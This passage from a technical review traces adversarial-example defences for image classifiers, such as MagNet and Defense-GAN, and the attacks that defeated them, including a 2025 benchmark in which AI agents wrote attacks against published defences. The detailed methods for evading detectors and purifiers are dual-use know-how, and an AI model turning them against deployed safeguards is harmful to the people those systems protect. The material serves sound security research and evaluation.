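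A defence that can reject images needs its own definition of accuracy. For adversarial examples, Meng and Chen count a result as correct if a detector rejects the image or if the classifier gives the reformed image the right label. These are their results, in percent:

| Attack | MNIST setting | Bare | MagNet | CIFAR-10 setting | Bare | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.005 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 0.025 | 46.0 | 99.9 |
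| FGSM, L∞ | 0.010 | 91.1 | 100.0 | 0.050 | 40.5 | 100.0 |
| Iterative, L∞ | 0.005 | 95.2 | 100.0 | 0.010 | 28.6 | 96.0 |
| Iterative, L∞ | 0.010 | 72.0 | 100.0 | 0.025 | 11.1 | 99.9 |
| Iterative, L2 | 0.5 | 86.7 | 99.2 | 0.25 | 18.4 | 76.3 |
| Iterative, L2 | 1.0 | 76.6 | 100.0 | 0.50 | 6.6 | 83.3 |
| DeepFool, L∞ | – | 19.1 | 99.4 | – | 4.5 | 93.4 |
| C&W, L2 | – | 0.0 | 99.5 | – | 0.0 | 93.7 |
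| C&W, L∞ | – | 0.0 | 99.8 | – | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| C&W, L0 | – | 0.0 | 92.0 | – | 0.0 | 77.5 |

MagNet's results against the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attacks were the most impressive at the time, because the L2 version had already defeated defensive distillation. MagNet withstood 99.5% of the L2 attack's examples on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10 without having trained on any of them.

Many of the other tests were weak. FGSM with ε at 0.005 changes each pixel by little more than one brightness level out of 255, and it left the undefended MNIST classifier 96.8% accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues had used an ε fifty times larger. In six of the ten MNIST tests, the undefended classifier still labelled at least 72% of the images correctly, so only DeepFool and the three C&W attacks seriously tested the defence.

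On CIFAR-10, larger changes to the images did more damage but were also easier to detect. MagNet did better against the iterative L2 attack at 0.50 than at 0.25, although the undefended classifier did worse. An attacker who ignores the detectors therefore gains little from making larger changes.

MagNet also lowered clean accuracy. On MNIST it fell from 99.4% to 99.1%, which Meng and Chen call negligible. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 90.6% to 86.8%, which they call small, though the number of errors rose by about 40%. The detectors probably don't account for the whole CIFAR-10 loss. If their false-positive rates on the test images matched the limits, they would reject at most about 2.5% of normal images (0.5% plus 1% for each of the two divergence detectors). The reformer would then account for at least 1.3 of the 3.8 percentage points lost.

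In several CIFAR-10 tests, MagNet's accuracy on attacked images was well above its 86.8% accuracy on clean images. Rejecting an attacked image counts as a success, while rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so the higher figures do not mean that MagNet recognised attacked images better. A user who needs a label for every image would get less from the defence than the table suggests.

Other researchers tested the detectors without the reformer. In *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which proposes a rival detector, MagNet's detectors caught 91.77% of adversarial examples on MNIST but only 50.36% on CIFAR-10, with false-positive rates of 0.40% and 1.28%. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* reports the same pattern. The detectors rarely rejected clean images and worked on MNIST, where the attacks made large changes, but they missed many of the smaller changes on CIFAR-10.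 These tests understate MagNet's overall performance because the reformer is meant to correct small changes that the detectors miss. They also show that on CIFAR-10 MagNet relies heavily on the reformer, which is a three-layer local filter.

Simpler filters can also do well against oblivious attacks. In *Feature Squeezing*, reducing each colour value from 8 bits to 4 raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on C&W L2 examples from 0% to 84%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of a 2-by-2 block, raised accuracy on L0 attacks from 0% to over 75%, close to MagNet's 77.5% on its own L0 test. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and attack settings differed. But neither filter was trained, so a good result against an oblivious attack is weak evidence that a defence has learned the data manifold.

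### The dip at middle confidence

Meng and Chen also ran the C&W L2 attack with the confidence parameter κ ranging from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10.

When κ is low, the adversarial image lies just across the boundary between two labels, and smoothing by the reformer usually brings it back. When κ is high, smoothing no longer reverses the error, but the change is large enough for the detectors to flag. At middle values of κ, the change can be too strong for the reformer to undo but too small for the detectors to flag. Accuracy therefore dips in this range, which Meng and Chen call a window of opportunity for the attacker.

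In their CIFAR-10 test, accuracy stayed above 80% even in the dip. On MNIST it stayed above 99% throughout, and they suggest that the classifier and defence were strong enough to prevent a dip.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, could not reproduce results this good. They trained their own copy of MagNet, using the published architectures and training settings and some help from Meng, and ran the C&W L2 attack on 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. On MNIST, MagNet's success rate dipped at κ values between 10 and 20, and 10% of the adversarial examples got through at the worst setting. On CIFAR-10, 52% got through at κ = 20.

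Their CIFAR-10 classifier had a clean accuracy of 86.91%, compared with 90.6% for the original, which may explain part of the gap. Meng and Chen released code demonstrating the oblivious defence against the C&W L2 attack, but Carlini and Wagner found that it did not include the CIFAR-10 defence or classifier, so it could not be used to determine the cause.

Lu and colleagues also tried to remove the dip. Adding the two divergence detectors to the MNIST version kept accuracy above 96% at every κ they tested with the C&W attack, but lowered clean accuracy from 99.13% to 97.75%. Using 256 filters per layer instead of three also helped, especially for κ between 5 and 25, and raised clean accuracy slightly, to 99.24%. The published autoencoders could therefore probably have been better, and Meng and Chen themselves said they had made little effort to optimise them.

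### White-box attacks and the case for secrecy

Meng and Chen reported that MagNet fails against a white-box attacker. When they ran the C&W attack on the reformer and classifier together, every adversarial example succeeded. Gu and Rigazio had found the same weakness in their own autoencoders.

Meng and Chen did not think a better autoencoder would solve the problem of white-box attacks. To have almost no adversarial examples, MagNet and the classifier together would have to agree with human judgement on almost every input off the manifold, and Meng and Chen saw no evidence that anyone could build such a system soon. Their conference slides, *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, call white-box defence impractical for this reason.

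The argument shows that adversarial examples will exist, but not that they must be small or easy to find. A defence could still be useful if it forced the attacker to make changes that people would notice. Meng and Chen chose to make the examples harder to find by hiding part of the defence.

The MagNet paper compares its use of randomness to cryptography. A good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret, there are too many keys to try, and no attack is better than trying them all. In MagNet, the trained autoencoder would serve as the key. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random for each device, session, test set or image. A gray-box attacker may know how the defender trained them, but not which one will process the image. If an adversarial example made for one autoencoder rarely works on another, the attacker has to find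 a change to the image that works on all of them.

The comparison with keys is imperfect because an adversarial example made for one autoencoder may well fool a similar one, whereas a nearly correct key is useless for reading a message encrypted with a good cipher. The defence therefore depends on how much the autoencoders differ in ways that matter to an attacker, as well as on how many there are. Meng and Chen explicitly state their assumption about transfer and leave its theoretical analysis to others.

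### Training autoencoders to differ

To make the autoencoders less alike, Meng and Chen train all n of them together with an extra term in the loss:

L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α · Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), average of all n reconstructions)

MSE is the mean squared error. The first sum penalises poor reconstructions. The second, which the formula subtracts, rewards each autoencoder for differing from the group's average. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

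The loss is lower when two autoencoders err by the same amount in opposite directions than when they err in the same direction. For example, suppose a single pixel has a true value of 0.5 and α is 0.2, the value used in the experiment. If both autoencoders output 0.6, each squared error is 0.01 and the outputs don't differ, so nothing is subtracted and the loss is 0.02. If one outputs 0.4 and the other 0.6, the squared errors are the same, but each output is 0.1 from the average, so the loss falls to 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.016.

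Rearranging the formula shows how strong this pressure is. If eᵢ is the error of autoencoder i on a pixel and ē is the average error, the loss for that pixel equals

n · ē² + (1 − α) · Σᵢ (eᵢ − ē)²

The first term is the error that the autoencoders share, and the second is the disagreement between them. With α at 0.2, the loss still penalises disagreement, at 80% of the full rate. The lowest possible loss is 0, reached when every autoencoder reproduces the image perfectly and their outputs are therefore identical. With α above 1, the loss would fall without limit as disagreement grew, and the reconstructions would get worse.

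The extra term therefore mildly encourages the autoencoders to make different errors on normal training images. The loss does not measure whether the same adversarial change gets past all of them, which is what matters to an attacker.

### The eight-autoencoder experiment

Meng and Chen tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders, labelled A to H. All had the same design, with eight filters in each hidden layer and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They trained the eight separately for three passes through the data and then together for ten more with the diversity loss.

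Meng and Chen removed the detectors for this test because the standard C&W attack targets a single network and cannot handle detectors that make separate decisions. They also set κ to 0, reasoning that MagNet relies on its detectors to stop high-confidence examples. They then attacked the classifier through each autoencoder in turn and tested the resulting images on all eight.

| Autoencoder used by the defender | Accuracy on adversarial examples |
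|---|---|
| The one the attacker used | 0.0–0.1% |
| Any one of the other seven | 90.5–94.1% |
| One of the eight at random | 80.3–81.7% |

The last row follows from the other two. A random choice matches the attacker's one time in eight, when accuracy is about 0%. The other seven times it averages about 92.5%:

⅛ × 0% + ⅞ × 92.5% ≈ 81%

With two autoencoders the same calculation gives 46%, and with sixteen it gives 87%. Adding more can only bring the figure closer to 92.5%, the accuracy when the attacker guesses wrong. If adversarial examples transferred more easily, that limit would be lower.

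Picking a new autoencoder for every image also means that an attacker who can submit the same adversarial image many times will meet the matching autoencoder once in every eight attempts on average. Guessing a cryptographic key by repeated attempts would take too long to be practical.

MagNet lowered accuracy on clean inputs slightly, from 90.6% for the undefended classifier to between 88.7% and 89.3% when a single autoencoder served as the reformer. Choosing among the autoencoders at random gave 89.0%.

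However, the experiment set κ to 0, which made transfer unlikely. At that setting, a slightly different reconstruction can easily undo the classifier's mistake, and Carlini and Wagner had already shown that raising κ makes transfer much more likely. Meng and Chen point out that testing high values of κ without the detectors would be unfair, but the experiment left open whether attacks with moderate values would transfer and still pass the detectors.

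Each attack also targeted only one autoencoder. Meng and Chen reasoned that a serious attacker would look for a change that fools all of them, and could train extra autoencoders to practise on, but their experiment did not include such an attack. The 81% figure therefore applies to an attacker who knows about the defence but makes only one guess at its parameters.

### What Meng and Chen left open

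Meng and Chen name two assumptions behind MagNet. One is that some function can measure how far an image lies from the manifold of normal images. The other is that some function can turn an image into a similar-looking one closer to the manifold. In their slides, they add that autoencoders must be able to approximate both functions.

Meng and Chen took their results as evidence that the assumptions are probably correct, but wrote that they could not rule out another explanation, that existing attacks were "not powerful enough". They hoped their work would encourage others to look for stronger attacks. Carlini and Wagner published one in November 2017, about a month after Meng and Chen were due to present MagNet at a conference in Dallas.

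## 2017 and 2018: the attacks on MagNet

Meng and Chen had conceded that MagNet could not withstand white-box attacks, and relied on hiding its parameters from a gray-box attacker. In November 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed that a gray-box attacker also succeeds almost every time. Six months later, Lu and colleagues got most of their adversarial examples past MagNet with an attack designed without taking the defence into account.

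### Carlini and Wagner's gray-box attack

The attacker does not know the defence's parameters, so it trains its own copies of the defence. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders for the attacker and a separate 16 for the defender. The attacker never sees the defender's 16 but knows the classifier's parameters, as Meng and Chen had assumed.

For each image x and a randomly chosen wrong label t, the attacker looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

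‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

The first term keeps the change small, as in the ordinary C&W attack. The other two terms push the classifier towards the label t and the detectors towards accepting the image. The constants c and d set their weights, and the attacker searches for good values of both at once.

The classifier loss is

ℓ_c(x′) = Σⱼ max( max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

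where Rⱼ is the attacker's reformer number j and Z gives the classifier's logits. Each term in the sum is the familiar C&W loss, calculated on the image as one reformer redraws it. Suppose that, after one reformer has redrawn the image, the target's logit is 10 and the highest other logit is 12. That reformer adds 2 to the loss. Its contribution falls to 0 when the two logits are level and, with κ at 1, to −1 when the target leads by 1. It cannot fall any further, so the attacker gains nothing by fooling the classifier more thoroughly through that reformer. The gradient then comes only from the reformers through which the attack has not yet succeeded by the required margin.

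The detector loss is

ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

Here Dⱼ(x′) is the score that detector j gives the image, such as its reconstruction error, and τⱼ is the threshold for rejection. If the threshold is 5 and the score is 5.8, the detector adds 0.8 to the loss, and it adds nothing once the score drops to 5. This term lets the attack account for the detectors, which Meng and Chen had left out of their own gray-box test. The loss uses the score instead of the detector's yes-or-no output because the score changes smoothly with the image and so has a useful gradient.

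The attacker also builds in a safety margin, because the defender's autoencoders will differ slightly from the copies. Setting κ to 1 instead of 0 gives the wrong label a small lead. The attacker's detectors are also stricter than the defender's: they reject 1% of normal validation images, while Carlini and Wagner give the defender's rate as 0.1%. With 5,000 validation images, the attacker's threshold would be at about the 51st-largest score and the defender's at the sixth-largest. An image that barely passes the attacker's detectors should therefore pass the defender's more comfortably. (MagNet's published limits for CIFAR-10 were higher than 0.1%, which would leave less of a margin.)

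Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent and tested the attack on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset:

| Dataset | Success against MagNet | Mean L2 change, bare classifier | Mean L2 change, MagNet | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |

The attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, a harder task than in Meng and Chen's untargeted tests. On sample digits covering every pairing of true and target labels, the attack failed only once, in an attempt to turn a 7 into a 6.

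### How much protection remained

MagNet still forced the attacker to make larger changes, but on CIFAR-10 they were too small to matter much. An L2 distance of 0.45 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 2.1 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 1.4 for the bare classifier. It is an eighth of 3.61, the distance between the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes in the sample mentioned earlier. On MNIST, the equivalent change per pixel rose from about 15 levels to 20.

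MagNet probably gave less protection than these figures suggest. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders, the confidence or the thresholds, and they say that doing so would yield smaller changes to the images. A white-box attacker could also drop the safety margins and target the defender's actual autoencoders. Training 32 copies would not hinder an attacker much, because MagNet's autoencoders are tiny.

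The same paper describes an attack on a much simpler defence, which trains the classifier on images with added Gaussian noise and limits the output of each unit to between 0 and 1. Even against a white-box attack, this defence raised the mean L2 change by 26% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10. MagNet's detectors and reformers raised it somewhat more, but the attacker in that case knew less.

### Why MagNet's own test missed the attack

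Meng and Chen tested eight autoencoders and found that adversarial examples made to attack one rarely worked on another. This result depended on attacking one autoencoder at a time.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the same direction of change fools the classifier through three autoencoders, but the attacker has to move the image by 0.30 for autoencoder A, 0.32 for B and 0.34 for C. An attack on A alone stops at the smallest change that works, 0.30, and so fails on B and C. The three autoencoders then seem to offer independent protection, but an attack on all three succeeds with a change of 0.34, which is only 13% larger.

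The attacker's copies do not need to include the defender's actual autoencoder. In the simplified example, if the defender's autoencoder and the attacker's 32 all come from the same training procedure, the chance that the defender's requires the largest change is one in 33, or about 3%. Training more autoencoders of the same kind would not help the defender, because the attacker only needs a representative sample. In a real attack, the attacker also fits the direction of the change to the 32 copies, and that direction may work less well on an autoencoder outside the set, though the safety margins help to compensate.

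Researchers already knew that this kind of attack could work. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) tested five image classifiers, holding out each in turn and building adversarial images to fool the other four. When any wrong label counted as a success, almost all the images also fooled the held-out classifier. In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner had also used transfer to beat detectors whose parameters the attacker did not know.

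Meng and Chen proposed training the defender's autoencoders with a loss that rewards differences between them. Carlini and Wagner do not say whether they used this loss, so they may not have tested that part of the proposal. At the published setting, however, the loss encouraged only mild differences.

Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone claiming gray-box security build adversarial examples on a copy of the defence. An attacker who lacks the exact parameters can do much better with such a copy than by transferring examples from the undefended classifier.

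### APE-GAN

Carlini and Wagner also broke *APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017), a defence closely related to MagNet. APE-GAN trains a reformer as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. In an ordinary GAN, a generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. APE-GAN's generator instead receives an adversarial image and is trained to return the clean original.

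The generator's training loss has two parts. Mean squared error, weighted at 0.7, penalises differences from the original image. The other part, weighted at 0.3, penalises output that the discriminator can recognise as a reconstruction. Shen and colleagues trained the generator only on FGSM examples, with ε at 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Gu and Rigazio had likewise trained their autoencoder on pairs of adversarial and clean images, but without a discriminator.

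APE-GAN's published results looked good. On C&W L2 examples, it cut the classifier's error from 100% to 1.5% on MNIST and to 30.5% on CIFAR-10, where the classifier already mislabelled 20.2% of clean images. It did less well on attacks that change only a few pixels, with an error of 27.0% on C&W L0 examples from MNIST. The error also rose when FGSM changes were larger than those in its training data, from 2.8% at ε = 0.3 to 21.0% at ε = 0.4 on MNIST.

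Shen and colleagues call these white-box attacks because the attacker had full access to the classifier. But the attacks did not account for the generator, so they tested the defence only against an oblivious attacker. Shen and colleagues released their code and invited others to break the defence.

Carlini and Wagner only had to change the C&W attack to calculate the logits on G(x′), the generator's output, instead of on x′. This white-box attack succeeded every time. The mean L2 change rose 6% on MNIST, from 2.04 to 2.17, and 67% on CIFAR-10, from 0.43 to 0.72.

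They then compared the images before and after cleaning. The adversarial images were on average 4.3 from the originals, and the cleaned versions were 5.8 away, about a third farther. The generator was making the attacker's changes worse, and faint lines in the attacked images became more pronounced after cleaning. (The paper does not explain why both distances are so much larger than the mean changes of 2.17 and 0.72, so the comparison between them is more informative than their absolute size.)

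A reformer should do the opposite. The generator had learned to move FGSM examples back towards their originals, but its training did not guarantee that it would do the same for examples that an attacker had designed to take the generator into account.

### The elastic-net attack

The next attack on MagNet came from a different choice of distance. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, had added an L1 penalty to the C&W attack. Their elastic-net attack, also called EAD, minimises

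c · f(x) + ‖x − x₀‖₂² + β · ‖x − x₀‖₁

where x₀ is the original image, x the altered one and f the C&W loss. The name comes from a statistical method that combines the same two penalties. With β at 0, the formula is the C&W attack.

The L1 penalty discourages small changes to many pixels. Changing 100 pixels by 0.01 each gives the same squared L2 distance (0.01) as changing one pixel by 0.1, but ten times the L1 distance (1 instead of 0.1). Raising β therefore pushes the attack towards larger changes to fewer pixels.

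Adding the penalty to the C&W attack's usual optimisation barely worked. In an MNIST test by Chen and colleagues, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the mean L1 distance only from 22.46 to 22.27. They replaced this optimisation with a method called iterative shrinkage-thresholding, which repeats two steps:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step on the C&W part of the objective, giving a provisional image z.
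2. Compare each pixel of z with the original. If they differ by no more than β, restore the original value. If they differ by more, move the pixel back towards the original by β, and keep it between 0 and 1.

The second step is shrinkage. Suppose β is 0.1 and a pixel was originally 0.50. If the gradient step moves it to 0.57, the shrinkage step resets it to 0.50. A provisional value of 0.80 becomes 0.70, and 0.30 becomes 0.40. Pixels that contribute little to the attack return exactly to their original values, while the important ones keep most of their change.

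With this method, raising β from 0 to 0.01 cut the mean L1 distance from 22.63 to 13.56 but raised the mean L2 distance from 1.95 to 2.40. The attack produces many successful images as it runs and returns one. The elastic-net rule selects the image with the lowest combined L1 and L2 penalty, and the L1 rule selects the one with the lowest L1 distance.

Concentrated changes also transferred better between networks. Chen and colleagues made adversarial examples against an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on one trained with defensive distillation. At the best confidence setting for each attack, nearly 99% of the EAD examples succeeded, compared with nearly 88% for C&W.

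### Breaking MagNet without knowing it was there

Lu and colleagues, including Pin-Yu Chen from the EAD paper, tried EAD on MagNet as an oblivious attack. They tested confidence values κ from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10, with β from 0.001 to 0.1. At its best settings, EAD got 90.2% of its examples past MagNet on MNIST, compared with 10% for the C&W L2 attack. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 79.8% and 52%.

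The group published fuller results later that year. Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, give MagNet's accuracy on adversarial examples at each confidence level. These are some of their figures, in percent, for EAD with β at 0.1 and the elastic-net rule:

| Confidence κ | MNIST, C&W | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, C&W | CIFAR-10, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
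| 0 | 98.7 | 78.1 | 80.1 | 70.7 |
| 10 | 91.5 | 11.7 | 50.3 | 26.4 |
| 20 | 91.4 | 12.1 | 48.0 | 26.8 |
| 30 | 96.2 | 22.5 | 62.9 | 38.4 |
| 40 | 98.5 | 33.1 | 72.3 | 45.3 |

The dip in MagNet's accuracy that Meng and Chen had described at middle confidence is much deeper with EAD. The 90% and 80% success rates come from the lowest points of the dip, and an attacker who knew nothing about MagNet would not know which κ to choose. At κ = 0, only 22% of EAD's examples got through on MNIST and 29% on CIFAR-10. The choice hardly matters on MNIST, because at least two-thirds got through at every tested κ from 5 to 40. It matters more on CIFAR-10, where MagNet's accuracy was back above 70% at κ = 60 and reached 90% at κ = 80.

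EAD also made larger changes than C&W. At the settings with the highest success rates, Lu and colleagues report mean L2 distances of 2.80 on MNIST and 0.81 on CIFAR-10 for EAD, compared with 1.48 and 0.13 for C&W. These figures need some caution, because several of the L1 distances reported for MNIST are smaller than the corresponding L2 distances, which is mathematically impossible. Size alone does not explain EAD's success, since raising κ also makes C&W's changes larger, but beyond the dip MagNet stops more of the C&W examples.

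Lu and colleagues attribute EAD's success to its shrinkage step, which removes unnecessary changes and leaves a sharper adversarial example. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They ruled out one alternative explanation, that MagNet was weak against L1 attacks because its autoencoders were trained on squared error. Autoencoders trained on mean absolute error still stopped C&W but not EAD. EAD also defeated the MNIST version of MagNet, even though it had both an L1 and an L2 detector.

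All of these results come from the group's own copy of MagNet, which did not match the published performance against C&W. EAD might have done less well against the original. But the group ran both attacks against the same copy, so its weakness cannot by itself explain the gap between 10% and 90%.

### Strengthened versions

Meng suggested ways to make MagNet more robust, and Lu and colleagues tested EAD on versions with the two divergence detectors added, with 256 filters per layer, or with both. The last column gives EAD's highest success rate across all the settings they tried:

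| Dataset | Version of MagNet | Clean accuracy | EAD's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Default | 99.13% | 90.2% |
| MNIST | Divergence detectors added | 97.75% | 55.6% |
| MNIST | 256 filters | 99.24% | 94.3% |
| MNIST | Both changes | 97.55% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Default | 83.33% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 filters | 83.40% | 93.7% |

(In their text, Lu and colleagues give lower rates of about 40%, 70% and 50% for the three modified MNIST versions, without explaining the difference.)

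The divergence detectors helped most, but how much they helped depended on β. They cut EAD's best success rate from 46.2% to 7.5% with β at 0.001 and the elastic-net rule, but only from 90.2% to 55.6% with β at 0.1.

The larger autoencoders had helped against C&W, but they made MagNet's worst result against EAD worse, especially on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that an autoencoder with more capacity copies its input more faithfully, including any strong, concentrated changes the attacker has made. If Lu and colleagues had tested only C&W, the larger autoencoders would have looked like a clear improvement.

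Hsu and colleagues tried another detector that, like the divergence detectors, compares the classifier's output for an image with its output for the autoencoder's reconstruction. It measures the mutual information between the two outputs, which is how much one reveals about the other, and rejects the image if it is too low. To estimate the mutual information, the detector uses a generator that can redraw the image as any of the ten classes.

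On MNIST, the new detector raised MagNet's accuracy on EAD examples at κ = 15 from 9.7% to 41.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.13% to 98.63%. Accuracy was now lowest at κ = 30, at 32.9%, so an attacker who adjusted the confidence could still get about two-thirds of the examples through. On CIFAR-10, the detector raised accuracy on EAD examples by at most three percentage points. Hsu and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the generator produced poorer images of CIFAR-10 classes.

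### Automated attacks in 2025

By 2025, language models could break a version of MagNet with little human help. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code for 51 implementations of published defences and had them write attacks. The agents first got the defence running, then made it differentiable so that gradients could pass through it, tried a single FGSM step, and extended this to an iterative attack.

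The agents failed to break most of the defences, often because they could not get old or messy research code to work. The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cut accuracy by more than half on 11 of the 51. MagNet was one of the easier defences to break. Five of the six agents reduced its accuracy from 71.1% to 0.4% or less, and the sixth, which used GPT-4o, produced no result. Across the benchmark, attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

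These were white-box attacks, which Meng and Chen had never expected MagNet to withstand. Carlini and Wagner's published attack may also have been in the models' training data. Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have simplified some defences or tuned them poorly, and the clean accuracy of 71.1% is well below what Meng and Chen or Lu and colleagues reported for MagNet.

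## 2018: stronger generative models in place of the autoencoder

MagNet's autoencoders were tiny, and their training did not guarantee that the output would look natural or keep the right label. Three defences published in 2017 and 2018 used more powerful networks to address these weaknesses. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use generative models, which learn enough about natural images to produce new ones. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) is closer to an ordinary denoising autoencoder, but its training takes the classifier into account.

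### PixelDefend

MagNet used reconstruction error as a rough measure of how unnatural an image is. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, instead estimated the image's probability directly, with a generative model called PixelCNN. It predicts each colour value from the ones before it, row by row, and multiplies the predictions together:

p(x) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Song and colleagues trained the model on clean images only. On CIFAR-10, it gave adversarial images lower probabilities than clean ones, even when no colour value had changed by more than 8 levels out of 255. Random noise of the same size also lowered the probability, though it reduced the classifier's accuracy only slightly.

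The model can serve as a detector by ranking a new image against the training images by probability. If only 499 of 50,000 training images are less probable than the new one, a normal image would have about a 1% chance of ranking that low.

To clean an image, PixelDefend looks for the most probable image near it:

maximise p(x*) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

Song and colleagues called this method "purification", now the general name for cleaning an input with a generative or denoising model before classifying it. An exact search would take far too long, so PixelDefend changes the colour values one at a time. For each value, PixelCNN assigns a probability to all 256 possible levels, and PixelDefend picks the most probable level within ε_defend of the original. If ε_defend is 16, a value of 100 can become anything from 84 to 116. PixelCNN then uses the new value in its next prediction. ε_defend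 has to be large enough to remove the attack but small enough that the images don't all end up looking much the same.

Wiyatno and colleagues note that PixelDefend closely resembles MagNet, except that one model acts as both detector and reformer. Song and colleagues tested PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 using oblivious attacks with a limit of 8 levels. Under the strongest of these attacks, an ordinary classifier had 46% accuracy with PixelDefend and 0% without it. PixelDefend also reduced clean accuracy from 92% to 85%.

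### Defense-GAN

An autoencoder can copy some of the attacker's changes into its output. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) tried to prevent this by giving the classifier only images from a GAN's generator. The generator G turns a latent code z, which is a short list of numbers, into an image. Because G was trained on clean images, it should be unable to reproduce most adversarial changes.

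Defense-GAN looks for the code whose image is closest to the input x:

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

The classifier then labels G(z*) instead of x. MagNet's encoder computes a code in one pass, but Defense-GAN searches for one by gradient descent. It takes 200 steps from each of ten random starting codes and keeps the best result.

The search is only approximate. In a test on MNIST with 100 steps, accuracy on clean digits was 70% with one starting code and 98% with ten. Searching for too long can reduce accuracy on adversarial digits, which peaked at about 93% with 400 steps and fell to 91% with 1,600, because the search starts to reproduce the attacker's noise.

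Samangouei and colleagues tested their defence against a white-box C&W attack, in which the attacker has full access to the defence. They reported 92–99% accuracy across four MNIST classifiers, compared with 2–4% for their version of MagNet.

### The high-level representation guided denoiser

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, worked on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. An ordinary denoising autoencoder lost too much detail in images of this size, cutting accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%. They therefore added connections that carry fine detail past the autoencoder's narrow middle, and trained it to predict the attacker's noise, which it then subtracts from the image.

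This denoiser removed more than 60% of the pixel changes made by attacks that could alter each pixel by up to 16 levels, but the classifier did no better on the denoised images. The small changes that remained grew as they passed through the classifier's layers, until its internal outputs were almost as wrong as they were without denoising. Gu and Rigazio had suspected a similar problem in their own autoencoders.

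HGD changes the loss. If x̂ is the denoised image and f_l gives the classifier's outputs at layer l, the loss is

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

The denoiser now has to restore what the classifier computes from the image. Liao and colleagues tried the last convolutional layer and the logits, among other choices. These are their accuracies at a limit of 16 levels, in percent:

| Defence | Clean images | Attacks on the bare classifier | Attacks transferred from another network |
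|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3 | 13.8 | 55.7 |
| Denoiser trained on logits | 76.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |

The denoiser trained on logits produced images that differed more from the originals, in pixel values, than the attacked images did. It removed some of the attacker's noise but also added changes that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer.

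A version of HGD came first among 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition organised by Google Brain. The competition tested each defence on attacks submitted by other teams, who did not know which defence they would face.

### Why gradient attacks seemed to fail

HGD is an ordinary network, so gradients pass through it easily. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are harder to attack because each runs a long loop for every image. In Defense-GAN, each step of the search is

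zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η · ∇_z ‖G(zₖ) − x‖₂²

where η is the step size. To find out how the final code depends on x, an attacker can "unroll" the loop, treating its 200 steps as the layers of one very deep network. The chain rule then multiplies together one derivative for each step. If every step shrinks the gradient by a tenth, less than a billionth of it is left after 200 steps. If every step enlarges it by a tenth, it grows nearly 200 million times.

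Song and colleagues tried this attack on PixelDefend. The gradients vanished, and the attack took about ten hours per 100 images to produce images identical to the originals. They also argued that an attacker would struggle to fool the generative model and the classifier together, because the two were trained separately. They took all this as evidence that such adversarial examples are hard to find, but released their code and invited attacks.

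Unrolling is also easy to get wrong. Each step of Defense-GAN's search uses a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate that gradient, which requires second derivatives. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a newer purifier that also runs a search, warns that an attack is no longer truly white-box if it treats the inner gradient as a constant. *CLIPure* (2025) describes how leaving out second derivatives made a purifier look more robust than it was.

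Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that such failures are poor evidence of robustness. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases in which a defence's design leaves an attacker without useful gradients, even though adversarial examples still exist. There are three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values.
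- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computations, such as unrolled loops.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and Defense-GAN partially.

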